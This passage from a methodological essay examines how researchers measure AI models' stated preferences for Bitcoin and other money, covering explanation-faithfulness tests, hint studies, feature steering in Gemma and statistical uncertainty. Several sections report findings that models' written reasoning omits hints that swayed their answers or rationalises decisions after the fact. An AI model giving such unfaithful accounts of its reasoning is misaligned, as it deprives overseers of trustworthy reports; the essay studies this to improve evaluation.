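For savings, the researcher might write in the new prompt that Bitcoin's users have lifted the cap on supply, which will now grow by 8% a year. Any odd statement about Bitcoin might lower its share, so the researcher also needs a control that changes a fact absent from the model's explanation, such as how long a payment takes to confirm.

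Models usually give several reasons for a choice, and one may be enough to support it when another is removed. Suppose the log-odds of a model choosing Bitcoin over a Treasury bill are 1.5 in the original scenario, 1.2 without the fixed supply, 1.1 without self-custody and −0.8 without either. A researcher who removed one reason at a time would find that the model still preferred Bitcoin each time and might wrongly conclude that neither reason mattered.

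Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on a related principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's other choices. Each model made a judgment, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five predictor models then guessed how it would judge a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

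gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that an outsider lacks.

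However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, so the stated principle can't have decided both cases. Similarly, if a model praises Bitcoin's scarcity but still recommends it after the supply starts to grow, scarcity may not have decided the recommendation.

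An explanation that gives a stock argument may score low even if it is true. For example, a predictor given only the model's choice of Bitcoin can already predict that scarcity was a reason, so the explanation may add little. The researcher should report the accuracy without explanations alongside the gain.

### Comparing answers before and after written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they reply. Researchers can test whether this text affects the answer by interrupting it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced three Qwen3 models to answer before any reasoning and again after each sentence of it. In Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. When the task was to choose a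 software tool, the answer almost never changed.

How well a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer depends on the kind of question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B by making them answer before they had finished reasoning, and by using probes, which are small classifiers that predict the final answer from a model's internal activity. On questions that mostly require recall, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, well before another language model could infer it from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews work with a similar finding, that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. Choosing between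 Bitcoin and a Treasury bill takes no long calculation, so it is probably closer to the recall questions.

Probes can mislead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) followed Boppana and colleagues' protocol as closely as its resources allowed on a model with 7 billion parameters, but couldn't decode the final answer early. Just before the model first mentioned an option it did not end up choosing, the probe identified that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30%. The probe was detecting what the model was about to write rather than what it would decide. Model size may explain the different results, because answers also became decodable later in the smaller models Boppana and colleagues studied. Forced answers are easier to interpret because the model actually gave them.

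As with paraphrases, random variation can look like an effect of reasoning. A model choosing between two options, with a constant 70% chance of picking Bitcoin, would give different answers before and after reasoning 42% of the time, even if the reasoning did nothing. With an open-weight model, the researcher can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of the options before and after the reasoning.

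A model does a lot of computation before its first token, so an answer that comes before the written reasoning isn't necessarily repeated from training data. Buchanan and Foster's models, for example, ranked unnamed portfolios consistently using one-token answers. An unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the written argument to reach it.

Models can also write arguments for decisions that someone else has imposed. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), probes of a model's internal activity could detect whether it would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When the researchers altered the activity that encoded the decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and its written reasoning often justified the new decision. A model's fluent argument for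 Bitcoin is therefore weak evidence that the argument led it to choose Bitcoin.

### Planting a hint

Another test is to add something to the prompt that pushes the model towards one answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the addition. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without hints towards a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The share of each model's switches in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

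These rates depend heavily on who does the judging. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models:

| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
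| The question's metadata give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An unauthorised look at the answer key revealed it | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the closest to the advice people read about money, and it produced the widest disagreement between the keyword search and Claude Sonnet 4. The keyword search counted any statement that a professor believed something, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the model's answer depended on that opinion.

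The wording of the hints may matter just as much. Chen and colleagues earlier found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A percentage from one such study can't serve as a general measure of how honest a model's explanations are.

Young also searched for hint-related keywords in the reasoning and in the final reply. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt required them to select exactly one answer, which left little reason to discuss anything else. Either way, a researcher who can see only the reply may miss influences that appear in the reasoning.

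*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) used hints closer to what a financial agent might encounter. The prompts revealed a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics, through a profile, emails, messages, notes or browsing history. The researchers then checked whether the model explicitly decided to tailor its answer to that preference, since a model can mention a preference without saying it will follow it.

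All 15 open-weight models stated a decision to follow the user's preference less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary spelled it out. They also did so 8 to 77 percentage points less often when the material came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message. Across all the prompts that revealed a preference, every model also followed it without saying so more often when it came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this second gap by at most 7 points. However, some answers may have matched the preference by coincidence, because each preference had only two sides and the answers that counted matched the user's side roughly half the time.

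To test a monetary preference, the researcher could add "Most of this firm's clients hold Treasury bills" to half the runs. Suppose the model picks Treasury bills in 20 of 100 runs without the sentence and 45 of 100 with it. The sentence then accounts for about 25 of the 45 choices. If only 5 of those 45 explanations mention the other clients, at least 20 leave out something that affected the choice. The researcher can make this estimate without being able to tell which 20 they are.

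The rest of an explanation can be true even if it leaves out a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint that had no influence. The hint test works best alongside the test that makes the stated reasons false, because together they check for missing reasons and for stated reasons that don't affect the answer.

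Researchers can't rely on published faithfulness figures for commercial models. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure and report faithfulness differently. A study of monetary preferences therefore has to run its own tests using questions about money.

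### Finding a Bitcoin feature inside Gemma

Wu studied the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. For each token, each layer of the model passes a list of 5,376 numbers to the next layer. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents each concept with many numbers that it also uses for other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that makes these lists easier to read. It learns to describe each list with features, only a few of which are active at once, and to rebuild the list from them. Each feature has a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that the autoencoder adds to the rebuilt list in proportion to the feature's activity. Many features respond to one recognisable topic.

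Wu used a published autoencoder with 16,384 features for the model's layer 16. To find a feature for Bitcoin, Wu ran the model on 15 prompts about Bitcoin and 45 about other cryptocurrency topics, traditional finance and non-financial subjects. Feature 11887 had an average activity of 28.5 on the Bitcoin prompts and zero on all the others. It separated the two groups nearly four times as clearly as the next-best feature. On 95 new prompts, it was active on all 45 about Bitcoin and weakly active on 3 of the other 50. It was active whether or not the text favoured Bitcoin, so it seems to represent the topic rather than an opinion of it.

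### Amplifying and suppressing the feature

Wu then steered the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations at layer 16 or subtracting it from them. The strength was 400, close to the feature's average peak of 381 on ordinary text about Bitcoin. Wu compared Bitcoin with each of seven other assets, in both option orders, using the probabilities the model gave to the assets' full names. Wu also steered the model in the portfolio test, which covered nine instruments and 324 investor profiles.

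| Measure | Suppressed | Unchanged | Amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons Bitcoin won, out of 7 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Bitcoin's average lead in log-probability | −5.73 | −2.31 | +2.99 |
| Mean share of portfolio in Bitcoin | 3.90% | 8.47% | 13.69% |
| Median share of portfolio in Bitcoin | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean share in all cryptocurrencies | 16.19% | 22.33% | 23.61% |

Random controls were essential because layer 16 is easy to disturb. At high strength, more than 80% of random directions changed Bitcoin's rank. But feature 11887 moved the comparisons further towards Bitcoin than any of 320 random controls at the same strength. The model still completed all five unrelated ranking tasks, such as ordering planets by size. At a strength of 770, it completed only two, so stronger steering would have damaged its general abilities.

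In the portfolios, amplification raised Bitcoin's share for 182 investors and lowered it for 14. The total allocated to cryptocurrencies hardly rose, so most of the extra Bitcoin replaced Ethereum or stablecoins.

Open-ended advice changed less. Bitcoin received a substantial section in none of the ten replies without steering, four of ten with amplification and two of ten with suppression. It was never the first recommendation. Ten replies per condition are too few for firm conclusions, but the results are a reason not to assume steering would change BPI's free-text results as much as it changed the pairwise choices.

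The unsteered result also depended on the method. Bitcoin won only 2 of 7 comparisons when Wu scored the probabilities the model gave each name, but 11 of 14 when the model wrote out its choice for each pair in both orders. Citing only the 2 of 7 as the model's real preference would leave out this conflicting result.

### Whether the model uses the feature by itself

The steering results are good evidence that this direction can change the model's financial choices. As Wu acknowledges, they don't show that the model uses this direction without steering. Adding a strong Bitcoin signal may simply make Bitcoin more prominent, as mentioning it several times in the prompt might.

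Two other results are evidence against interpreting the feature as a preference for Bitcoin. The model already favoured Bitcoin in questions about a crisis or an investment, and amplifying the feature slightly reduced Bitcoin's lead. Wu also built a direction from 12 pairs of texts that recommended or rejected Bitcoin. This direction was almost unrelated to feature 11887, and adding it did not change the model's choices.

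Smaller Gemma 3 models also have Bitcoin features, but their influence varies. At a lower strength, the feature had more influence than all 50 random features in the 1B model and 80% of them in the 4B model. In the 12B model it had more influence than only 62% of them, barely better than a randomly chosen feature would do. Finding a feature that responds to Bitcoin therefore doesn't show that it affects the model's decisions, and researchers must test its influence separately.

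Wu also repeated the steering with the assets described rather than named. Across nine versions, the average log-probability margin of the Bitcoin-like instrument rose from −7.45 to −5.90. In odds, that is a change from about 1,700 to 1 against it to about 365 to 1. The margin rose in every version, but the model still overwhelmingly chose the conventional instrument.

Wu concludes that the feature represents the concept of Bitcoin and not just the word. As a control, Wu steered the model on comparisons between anonymous instruments that resembled gold and a Treasury bill, or cash and a bank deposit. Their average margin fell from +5.52 to +3.09, whereas the margin in the anonymous Bitcoin comparisons rose, and Wu takes this as a sign that the effect is specific to Bitcoin. But both margins moved towards zero, so steering may have made the model less decisive about anonymous options in general.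 That can't explain the named comparisons, in which Bitcoin went from losing to winning, though it weakens the evidence that the feature works without the name. Steering the same anonymous pairs with random features would help to settle the question.

### Tracing how an answer forms

To study the model without steering it, Wu used transcoders, which are networks that imitate parts of each layer using features that are easier to interpret. Together they form a replacement model that lets researchers trace how much each feature contributes to an answer's score. Wu did this for the answers "Bitcoin" and "gold" on a small set of prompts, including six that asked the model to recall an asset.

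In five of those six, features for both Bitcoin and gold were active before the answer, although the prompt named neither. Their relative influence changed with the wording of the question and matched the eventual choice. Removing an asset's feature from the replacement model lowered that asset's score, while removing random features had much less effect. Removing an asset's feature had a weaker effect when the prompt named both assets, presumably because the model could then get the same information from the prompt.

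The way the model compares options doesn't seem to be specific to money. The parts of the model that drove its choice between two monetary options also drove its choices between products and between environmental options. Five searches for a mechanism used only for money found none. This suggests the model recalls candidate assets and then compares them using a general mechanism.

Such a process could combine repetition of the training data with reasoning. The training corpus may determine which assets the model recalls and how strongly, while the comparison depends on the case in the prompt. BPI's open-ended questions allow both. But the evidence is limited to one replacement model and a few prompts, and Wu didn't test whether the features it found are connected to feature 11887.

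Researchers could use the same methods to test the reasons that models give. Suppose a model says it chose Bitcoin for its fixed supply, and a researcher finds a feature that responds to scarcity in texts about gold, land and rare stamps as well as Bitcoin. If suppressing that feature lowers Bitcoin's share of the model's choices more than suppressing random features does, the stated reason probably contributes to the choice. The researcher should also check that the model can still state Bitcoin's supply limit. If it can't, the intervention may have removed that fact rather than the weight the model gives to scarcity.

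## How much one study can show

A large number of answers can make a result look more certain than it is. The Bitcoin Policy Institute advertises 9,072 "controlled experiments", but they come from 36 models answering the same 28 scenarios nine times each, which makes only 1,008 combinations of model and scenario. Repeating a scenario with the same model usually adds much less information than giving it a new one.

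### Why repeated answers count for less

The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of answers, m is the number of repeats for each combination, and r is the correlation between repeats. If r is 0, a repeat is as informative as a new combination, and if r is 1, it is just a copy.

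BPI's published figures don't include r. Suppose it is 0.9, so two answers from the same model to the same scenario agree on whether to choose Bitcoin about 95% of the time. The effective sample size is then 9,072 / 8.2, about 1,106, and the 95% margin of error on the headline figure of 48.3% grows from 1.0 to 2.9 points. The exact value of r makes little difference, since the margin is 2.3 points if r is 0.5 and 3.1 if r is 1.

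The answers are probably highly correlated, because a third of them are labelled temperature 0, a setting the Bitcoin Policy Institute describes as "fully deterministic". If that is right, the three random seeds produced the same reply each time, and 1,680 answers from 30 of the models would be copies. The other six models didn't support temperature or seed settings, so the institute's researchers ran them at their defaults. In practice some variation remains at temperature 0. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites tests in which differences in computing infrastructure changed models' accuracy even at that setting, with a standard deviation of up to nine points.

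Repeating questions helps somewhat, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which the questions range evenly from ones a model never gets right to ones it always does. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

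### The scenarios are the tighter limit

The right margin of error depends on what the researcher wants the percentage to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to preferences, even though they can't be scored for accuracy.

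If a claim covers only BPI's 28 scenarios and 36 models, the only uncertainty comes from randomness between repeats. With r at 0.9, the margin is then about 0.3 points, so the simple margin of 1.0 points is too wide. But that simple margin is far too narrow for a claim about how these models make monetary choices in general, because the 28 scenarios are a small sample of the decisions they might face.

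BPI's published results don't show Bitcoin's share for each scenario, so we have to assume how much that share varies between scenarios. The table gives the 95% margin of error for three possible standard deviations between scenarios in the same role. The margins are based on the t-distribution, which makes them wider when there are few observations.

| Standard deviation between scenarios | Margin for all 28 scenarios | Margin for the seven in one role |
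|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 3.9 points | 9.2 points |
| 20 points | 7.8 points | 18.5 points |
| 30 points | 11.7 points | 27.7 points |

A spread of 30 points is plausible, since one savings scenario is about an emergency reserve and another is about independence from all institutions. With that spread, the interval for savings would be 79.1% plus or minus 27.7 points, which goes above 100%. A share can't exceed 100%, so a simple margin doesn't suit one this close to the limit. The lower end, 51%, is still a useful warning about how little seven scenarios can establish.

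BPI could have had a much smaller margin of error with the same number of answers. Each model gave 252 answers, enough to cover 84 scenarios in three wordings each, with no repeats. Assuming a 30-point spread, the margin would fall to about 6.5 points overall and 13.7 for each role. Messing found a similar advantage on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls for more questions first and then for more wordings.

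More scenarios can't compensate for having only one system prompt, though. A simplified version of Messing's formula shows why:

variance of the result = scenario variance / N + prompt variance / V + repeat variance / (N × V × R)

where N is the number of scenarios, V is the number of prompt versions and R is the number of repeats. BPI used one system prompt, so V is 1 and the prompt variance stays at full size. Suppose different reasonable system prompts would move Bitcoin's share with a standard deviation of 10 points. The overall margin would then be about 23 points instead of 12, and no number of extra scenarios could bring it below about 20. Five system prompts would reduce it to about 14.

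In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% too small. The true uncertainty was therefore about two to three times the usual estimate. That estimate also becomes more misleading as a study grows, because it keeps shrinking while the error from the prompt stays the same.

### Reporting the uncertainty

The simplest valid method is to average all 324 answers to each scenario and treat the resulting 28 shares as the data. The standard error for a role is the standard deviation of its seven shares divided by the square root of seven. To combine the roles, the researcher adds the four squared standard errors, takes the square root and divides by four. This treats the four roles as fixed, so the large difference between saving and settlement doesn't add to the standard error.

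Statisticians call this clustering. The formula for groups of any size adds a term for answers in the same group that deviate from the average together. Miller found that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, and nearly doubled it on a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages. *evalci* (2026) provides software for these calculations, including those for repeated answers to the same question.

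With only a few clusters, even these intervals tend to be too narrow, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in simulations in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the usual justification for calculating a margin from a standard error.) Even with 100 independent questions, their intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When every answer is the same, the usual interval has zero width.

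In BPI's follow-up, one model chose the same instrument in all 63 of its answers for one role. If those answers were independent, the Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend, would run from 94% to 100%. But the model answered each of seven scenarios nine times, and counting each scenario only once widens the interval to 65% to 100%.

A multilevel model can handle all the sources of variation together. For BPI's data, it could be

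log-odds of Bitcoin = role + scenario + developer + model + (model × scenario)

The last term allows for a language model favouring Bitcoin unusually often in a particular scenario. The researcher estimates how much variation comes from each source and calculates an interval that accounts for all of them. The UK's AI Security Institute recommends statistical models of this type for evaluations in which repeats are grouped by question and questions by subject area. Because BPI had only six developers, its estimate of the variation between developers would be imprecise, and a Bayesian version would reflect this in wider intervals.

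Such a model can also reveal differences that don't show up in an average. NIST's *New Report* compares two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. On one set, models answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. Two types of monetary scenario could differ in the same way even if models chose Bitcoin equally often in both. In one type, models might choose Bitcoin about half the time in every scenario, while in the other, they might choose it almost always in half the scenarios and almost never in the rest.

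A researcher comparing two models on the same scenarios should subtract one model's share from the other's in each scenario and compute the interval from those differences. If the two sets of shares vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with treating the sets as independent. The scenarios might still favour one model's way of interpreting them, and pairing can't remove that bias.

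The report should also state what its interval leaves out. *GYROval*, for example, computes intervals by resampling its 225 short scenarios 2,000 times and says that variation between prompts is outside its scope. It also cites an earlier study to show that this omission matters. On 15 of that study's 25 tasks, some pairs of paraphrased prompts ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's separate draft on running evaluations also advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to extend results beyond a test's intended scope.

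### How the choice of models changes the headline

BPI gives every model equal weight, and 12 of its 36 models come from Anthropic, whose models also choose Bitcoin most often. The counts published by the Bitcoin Policy Institute allow other weightings:

| Models included and their weights | Bitcoin | Stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 models equally (BPI's method) | 48.3% | 33.2% |
| Six developers equally | 43.8% | 36.9% |
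| The four flagship models BPI highlights | 45.6% | 39.1% |
| All models except Anthropic's | 38.4% | 41.3% |

Weighting the developers equally cuts Bitcoin's lead over stablecoins from 15 points to 7, and excluding Anthropic reverses it. A real analysis would have no reason to exclude Anthropic, but doing so shows how much the overall ranking depends on one company's models. Bitcoin's lead in savings is much more reliable, since it appeared among all six developers' models.

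The right way to weight models in an average depends on the claim. A researcher describing the models that companies offer might weight each developer equally and use only its current models, while one describing the advice that people receive should weight each model by how often people use it. An average over 36 models of different ages that the investigators chose doesn't estimate either of these quantities.

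The variation between developers also limits any claim about models in general. If the six developers were a random sample of all developers, the average of 43.8%, which weights each developer equally, would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

### What stability across temperatures rules out

Bitcoin's share varied by only 0.6 points across the three temperatures that the Bitcoin Policy Institute used, so the headline result is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling. Three independent groups of 3,024 answers would typically differ by about 1.5 points, so the smaller spread is weak evidence that the repeated answers were highly correlated. That correlation is why the 9,072 answers count for fewer than 9,072 independent answers.

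The temperature test can't detect a framing effect, though. If the words "censorship resistance" add 20 points to Bitcoin's share, they add about 20 points at each temperature, and the three results still agree. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) handles this better by measuring random variation and the effect of wording separately. It describes asking each question with 10 random seeds and one wording, and then with 30 versions of the prompt at temperature 0.

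Stability across temperatures doesn't imply stability across wordings. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), changing the temperature made no significant difference to models' answers about values. Changing the wording moderately affected what the models said about their own values but hardly affected their choices in decision tasks.

The effect of wording also varies greatly between studies. In *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), Schwager, Hau and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open-weight models playing five characters. On many questions, changes that should have made no difference, such as a reworded instruction or a new symbol for an option, accounted for more of the explained variation than the characters did. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), prompts explained 36% of the variation in originality, close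 to the 41% explained by the choice of model. But in Messing's safety test, prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of judge model mattered far more.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because Messing's prompt versions had to keep the task the same, while a different creative prompt may change the task. Still, the figures are a good reason to run a small pilot with several wordings before deciding how to allocate the budget. For monetary preferences, Wu's finding that Bitcoin's rank depended strongly on the frame suggests that a large share of the budget should go to varying the prompts.

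### BPI's follow-up

In the third quarter of 2026, the Bitcoin Policy Institute tested 13 new models from nine developers. It kept the original questions, system prompt and classification method, and collected 3,276 answers.

| Role | Original 36 models | New 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | Bitcoin, 79.1% | Bitcoin, 70.8% |
| Setting prices | Bitcoin, 47.0% | Fiat and bank money, 46.9% |
| Payments | Stablecoins, 53.2% | Stablecoins, 73.5% |
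| Settlement | Stablecoins, 43.4% | Stablecoins, 46.9% |

BPI says these results "confirm our prior research results", which is fair for saving and payments. Bitcoin was the most common savings answer for each of the 13 models, although two chose it only about 40% of the time. Stablecoins were the top payments answer by a wider margin than before, so the division between saving and spending isn't limited to the first set of models.

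The follow-up doesn't confirm the original result for setting prices. Fiat's share tripled from 15.7%, and fiat replaced Bitcoin as the leading choice. BPI reports this as the biggest shift, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the follow-up confirms the original study, or with the original finding, headed "Fiat Rejected Across All 36 Models". The shift may reflect a real difference in newer models, since some of the newest models in the original study already chose fiat more often than their predecessors. Across all roles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 27.0% of answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none.

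These comparisons don't show that any model changed its preference, because the two studies tested different models. They also used different sampling settings, with the new models running at their providers' defaults, but this probably can't explain a 31-point rise for fiat because temperature mattered little in the original study. The mix of models matters more. In the follow-up, individual models chose Bitcoin for saving in 39.7% to 85.7% of answers. With that much variation, the average of 70.8% has a margin of error of about 10 points if the 13 models are a sample of new models, so the fall from 79.1% could come from which models BPI happened to include.

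The comparison would have been much stronger if BPI had also rerun a few models from the original study at the same time and with the new settings. If those models had still chosen Bitcoin for saving in about 79% of answers, the difference would have come from the new models. If their share had also fallen, BPI could have looked for a cause in the settings or in changes to the services that run the models.

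### Repeating a study and testing it independently

A repeat with the same questions can reveal a fluke, a data error or a result limited to a few models. But any slant in the questions will affect both studies. If BPI's seven savings scenarios favour Bitcoin by 15 points more than typical savings decisions would, the original and the follow-up are both about 15 points too high, and comparing them won't reveal the error. The follow-up doesn't include the other framings that BPI had promised to test.

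Wu also repeated part of an experiment under the same conditions. Bitcoin ranked fifth of eight in both runs, and four of the nine models gave the same average order, so the measurement is fairly repeatable. Wu says the intervals for the name and profile comparisons cover only the effect of the list's order.

Wu's work is a better test of BPI's claim than another run of BPI's prompts would be, because a different investigator used different wording, a list of options and no judge model. Bitcoin still came first for an "autonomous economic agent", which supports BPI's result under that role, but it didn't come first as "reliable money", which counts against a general preference. Another run of BPI's prompts couldn't have separated a preference under that role from a general one.

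A closer independent test would keep BPI's open-ended format and four roles but change everything else. New investigators would write their own scenarios from a short description of each role, without seeing BPI's. They would also write several system prompts, choose the models by a fixed rule and use a different judge. If the result still held, it would be about the roles of money rather than BPI's particular questions.

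### The sponsor's interest and the investigators' choices

BPI researches Bitcoin policy, and one of its conclusions is that AI agents "will demand Bitcoin infrastructure". According to the study's website, one author previously led policy at the company BTC Inc, another led Bitcoin and AI policy for a US senator, and a third is particularly interested in bringing Bitcoin into economies of AI agents. These connections don't make the counts wrong, and BPI discloses them. It also publishes results that contradict its argument. For example, it notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers go against the idea that smarter models prefer Bitcoin, though it still lists "Smarter Models Prefer Bitcoin More" among its additional findings.

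An interest matters most where investigators have a choice, such as which scenarios to write, how to group the answers and which figure to put in the headline. These choices can change a study's conclusion even when every number is correct. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines whether an internal measurement rises or falls with model size. In every model family tested, changing the wording of the prompt reversed the trend, so a researcher could get either result by choosing the prompt. Messing cites a labelling study by Baumann and colleagues, which found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects.

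Prior registration limits this freedom. Before collecting any answers, the researcher deposits a dated plan with an outside registry. For a study of money, the plan should specify the scenarios, system prompts, models, sampling settings, categories, weights and main result, as well as what result would count against the hypothesis. For example, BPI could have registered a requirement that Bitcoin lead in at least five of the seven savings scenarios and under every system prompt. The researcher can still add analyses later, but labels them as exploratory in the report.

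A registered study can still ask a slanted question. The best protection is to have people with opposite expectations write the scenarios together, or to have each side write half. If Bitcoin leads in both halves, critics can't easily blame the wording. If it leads only in the half its supporters wrote, the wording is probably responsible.

BPI publishes counts and a sample quotation for each model. If it released every reply, labeled with its scenario, anyone could replace the assumed 30-point spread with the actual one, compute clustered intervals and regroup the answers. The file should also record the exact model version, the date, the settings, the complete prompt and the judge's label.

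These records become more important when developers retire models, because nobody can then repeat the original test. Published results can also lag behind current models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic Measured Claude's Values Across Models and Languages* that Anthropic's study of its models' values covered three versions of Claude that were already legacy models by July 2026, and that nobody had published a similar profile of the current ones. A study of monetary preferences should therefore date its claims and name the versions it tested. It should also include some open-weight models, since researchers can keep copies and rerun them alongside each new generation.

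### A scale of evidence for a preference claim

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model answers one prompt many times | This model usually gives this answer to this prompt | One model's nine answers to a BPI scenario |
| Many models answer many scenarios under one system prompt | These models tend to choose this way under this prompt | BPI's original study |
| New models give the same result on the same questions | The tendency isn't limited to the first models | BPI's follow-up, for saving and payments |
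| The result holds across wordings and frames, with intervals that cover scenarios and prompts | The models tend to choose this way in a defined type of decision | Wu varied the frames, and Bitcoin's rank changed with them |
| Independent investigators get the same result with their own scenarios, a registered plan and public replies | Models in general tend to choose this way in that type of decision | A new test of saving and payments that keeps only BPI's open-ended format and roles |

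## From a stated preference to what a deployed system does

Even if independent investigators confirmed that models prefer Bitcoin for saving, they would have shown only what models answer when asked. The company that runs an agent (the operator), the user and the payment system usually determine in advance most of how the agent pays a bill or holds a balance. A stated preference can affect real money only where they leave the agent a choice.

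### What stands between an answer and a payment

| What comes between | Case where the preference has no effect | Case where it might decide |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | "Keep all funds in the company's dollar account" | "Store the surplus until next quarter" |
| User's goal | Pay a euro invoice by Friday | Put $5,000 aside for next year, in any form |
| Connected wallets and payment systems | The agent has one wallet, which holds one stablecoin | The agent can use a bank account and a Bitcoin wallet |
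| Fees and law | The operator's licence forbids it to hold cryptocurrency | Both instruments are lawful and cost about the same |
| Approval steps | A treasurer rejects every purchase of a volatile asset | The agent can move up to $1,000 without asking |
| Model version | The operator upgrades to a model with different leanings | The operator keeps the version that researchers tested |

BPI removed most of these limits by telling each model, in the system prompt, that it was an autonomous agent managing its own resources. Few companies will give a purchasing agent that much freedom.

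The connected payment system may limit an agent's choices the most, because it determines which instruments the agent can use. The blockchain data company Dune describes one such system, MPP, in which an agent gets a spending limit approved in advance and then makes many small payments within it. Visa contributed a version of MPP for cards, and Lightspark extended it to Lightning, a network for fast Bitcoin payments. An agent connected only to the card version can't pay in Bitcoin, even if its model favors Bitcoin in tests.

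An agent with several payment systems available may choose between them on practical grounds. Fidelity Digital Assets, which has a commercial interest in cryptocurrency, expects agents to route payments by cost, reliability and what the recipient accepts. It also points out that established payment networks can extend credit, which is hard to replicate with cryptocurrency. A model that prefers Bitcoint might still pay by credit card because the operator has no money in its account until the end of the month.

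The model version matters because operators upgrade often. In BPI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose fiat money much more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an operator that upgraded from 4.5 to 4.6 could unintentionally change its agent's monetary preferences.

A simple formula shows how much a preference could change what agents hold:

change in Bitcoin's share of agents' money = d × (p − p₀)

Here d is the share of the money for which the operator lets the model choose the form, p is the share of that money the model would put in Bitcoin, and p₀ is the share the operator would have put there anyway. If operators let the model choose for 5% of the money, and the model puts 80% of that in Bitcoin where the operators would have put 10%, Bitcoin's share of all the money rises by 3.5 percentage points. BPI's savings questions provide an estimate of p under one system prompt, but not of d, which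 probably matters more.

A model's preferences could also have an effect before any agent starts work. A developer might ask a model which wallet to build into a product, and the answer could determine which monetary instrument thousands of agents use without ever facing a choice. In that case, studying the advice models give developers would be more useful than casting the model as an agent.

### Whether models' choices match what they say

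Research on other subjects suggests that a model's stated preferences may or may not match its behavior. In Mahajan and colleagues' experiment, one model's stated values matched its choices in moral dilemmas poorly or fairly well, depending on whether the questions about values allowed neutral answers. Even a close match in moral dilemmas wouldn't show what the model would do with a real financial account.

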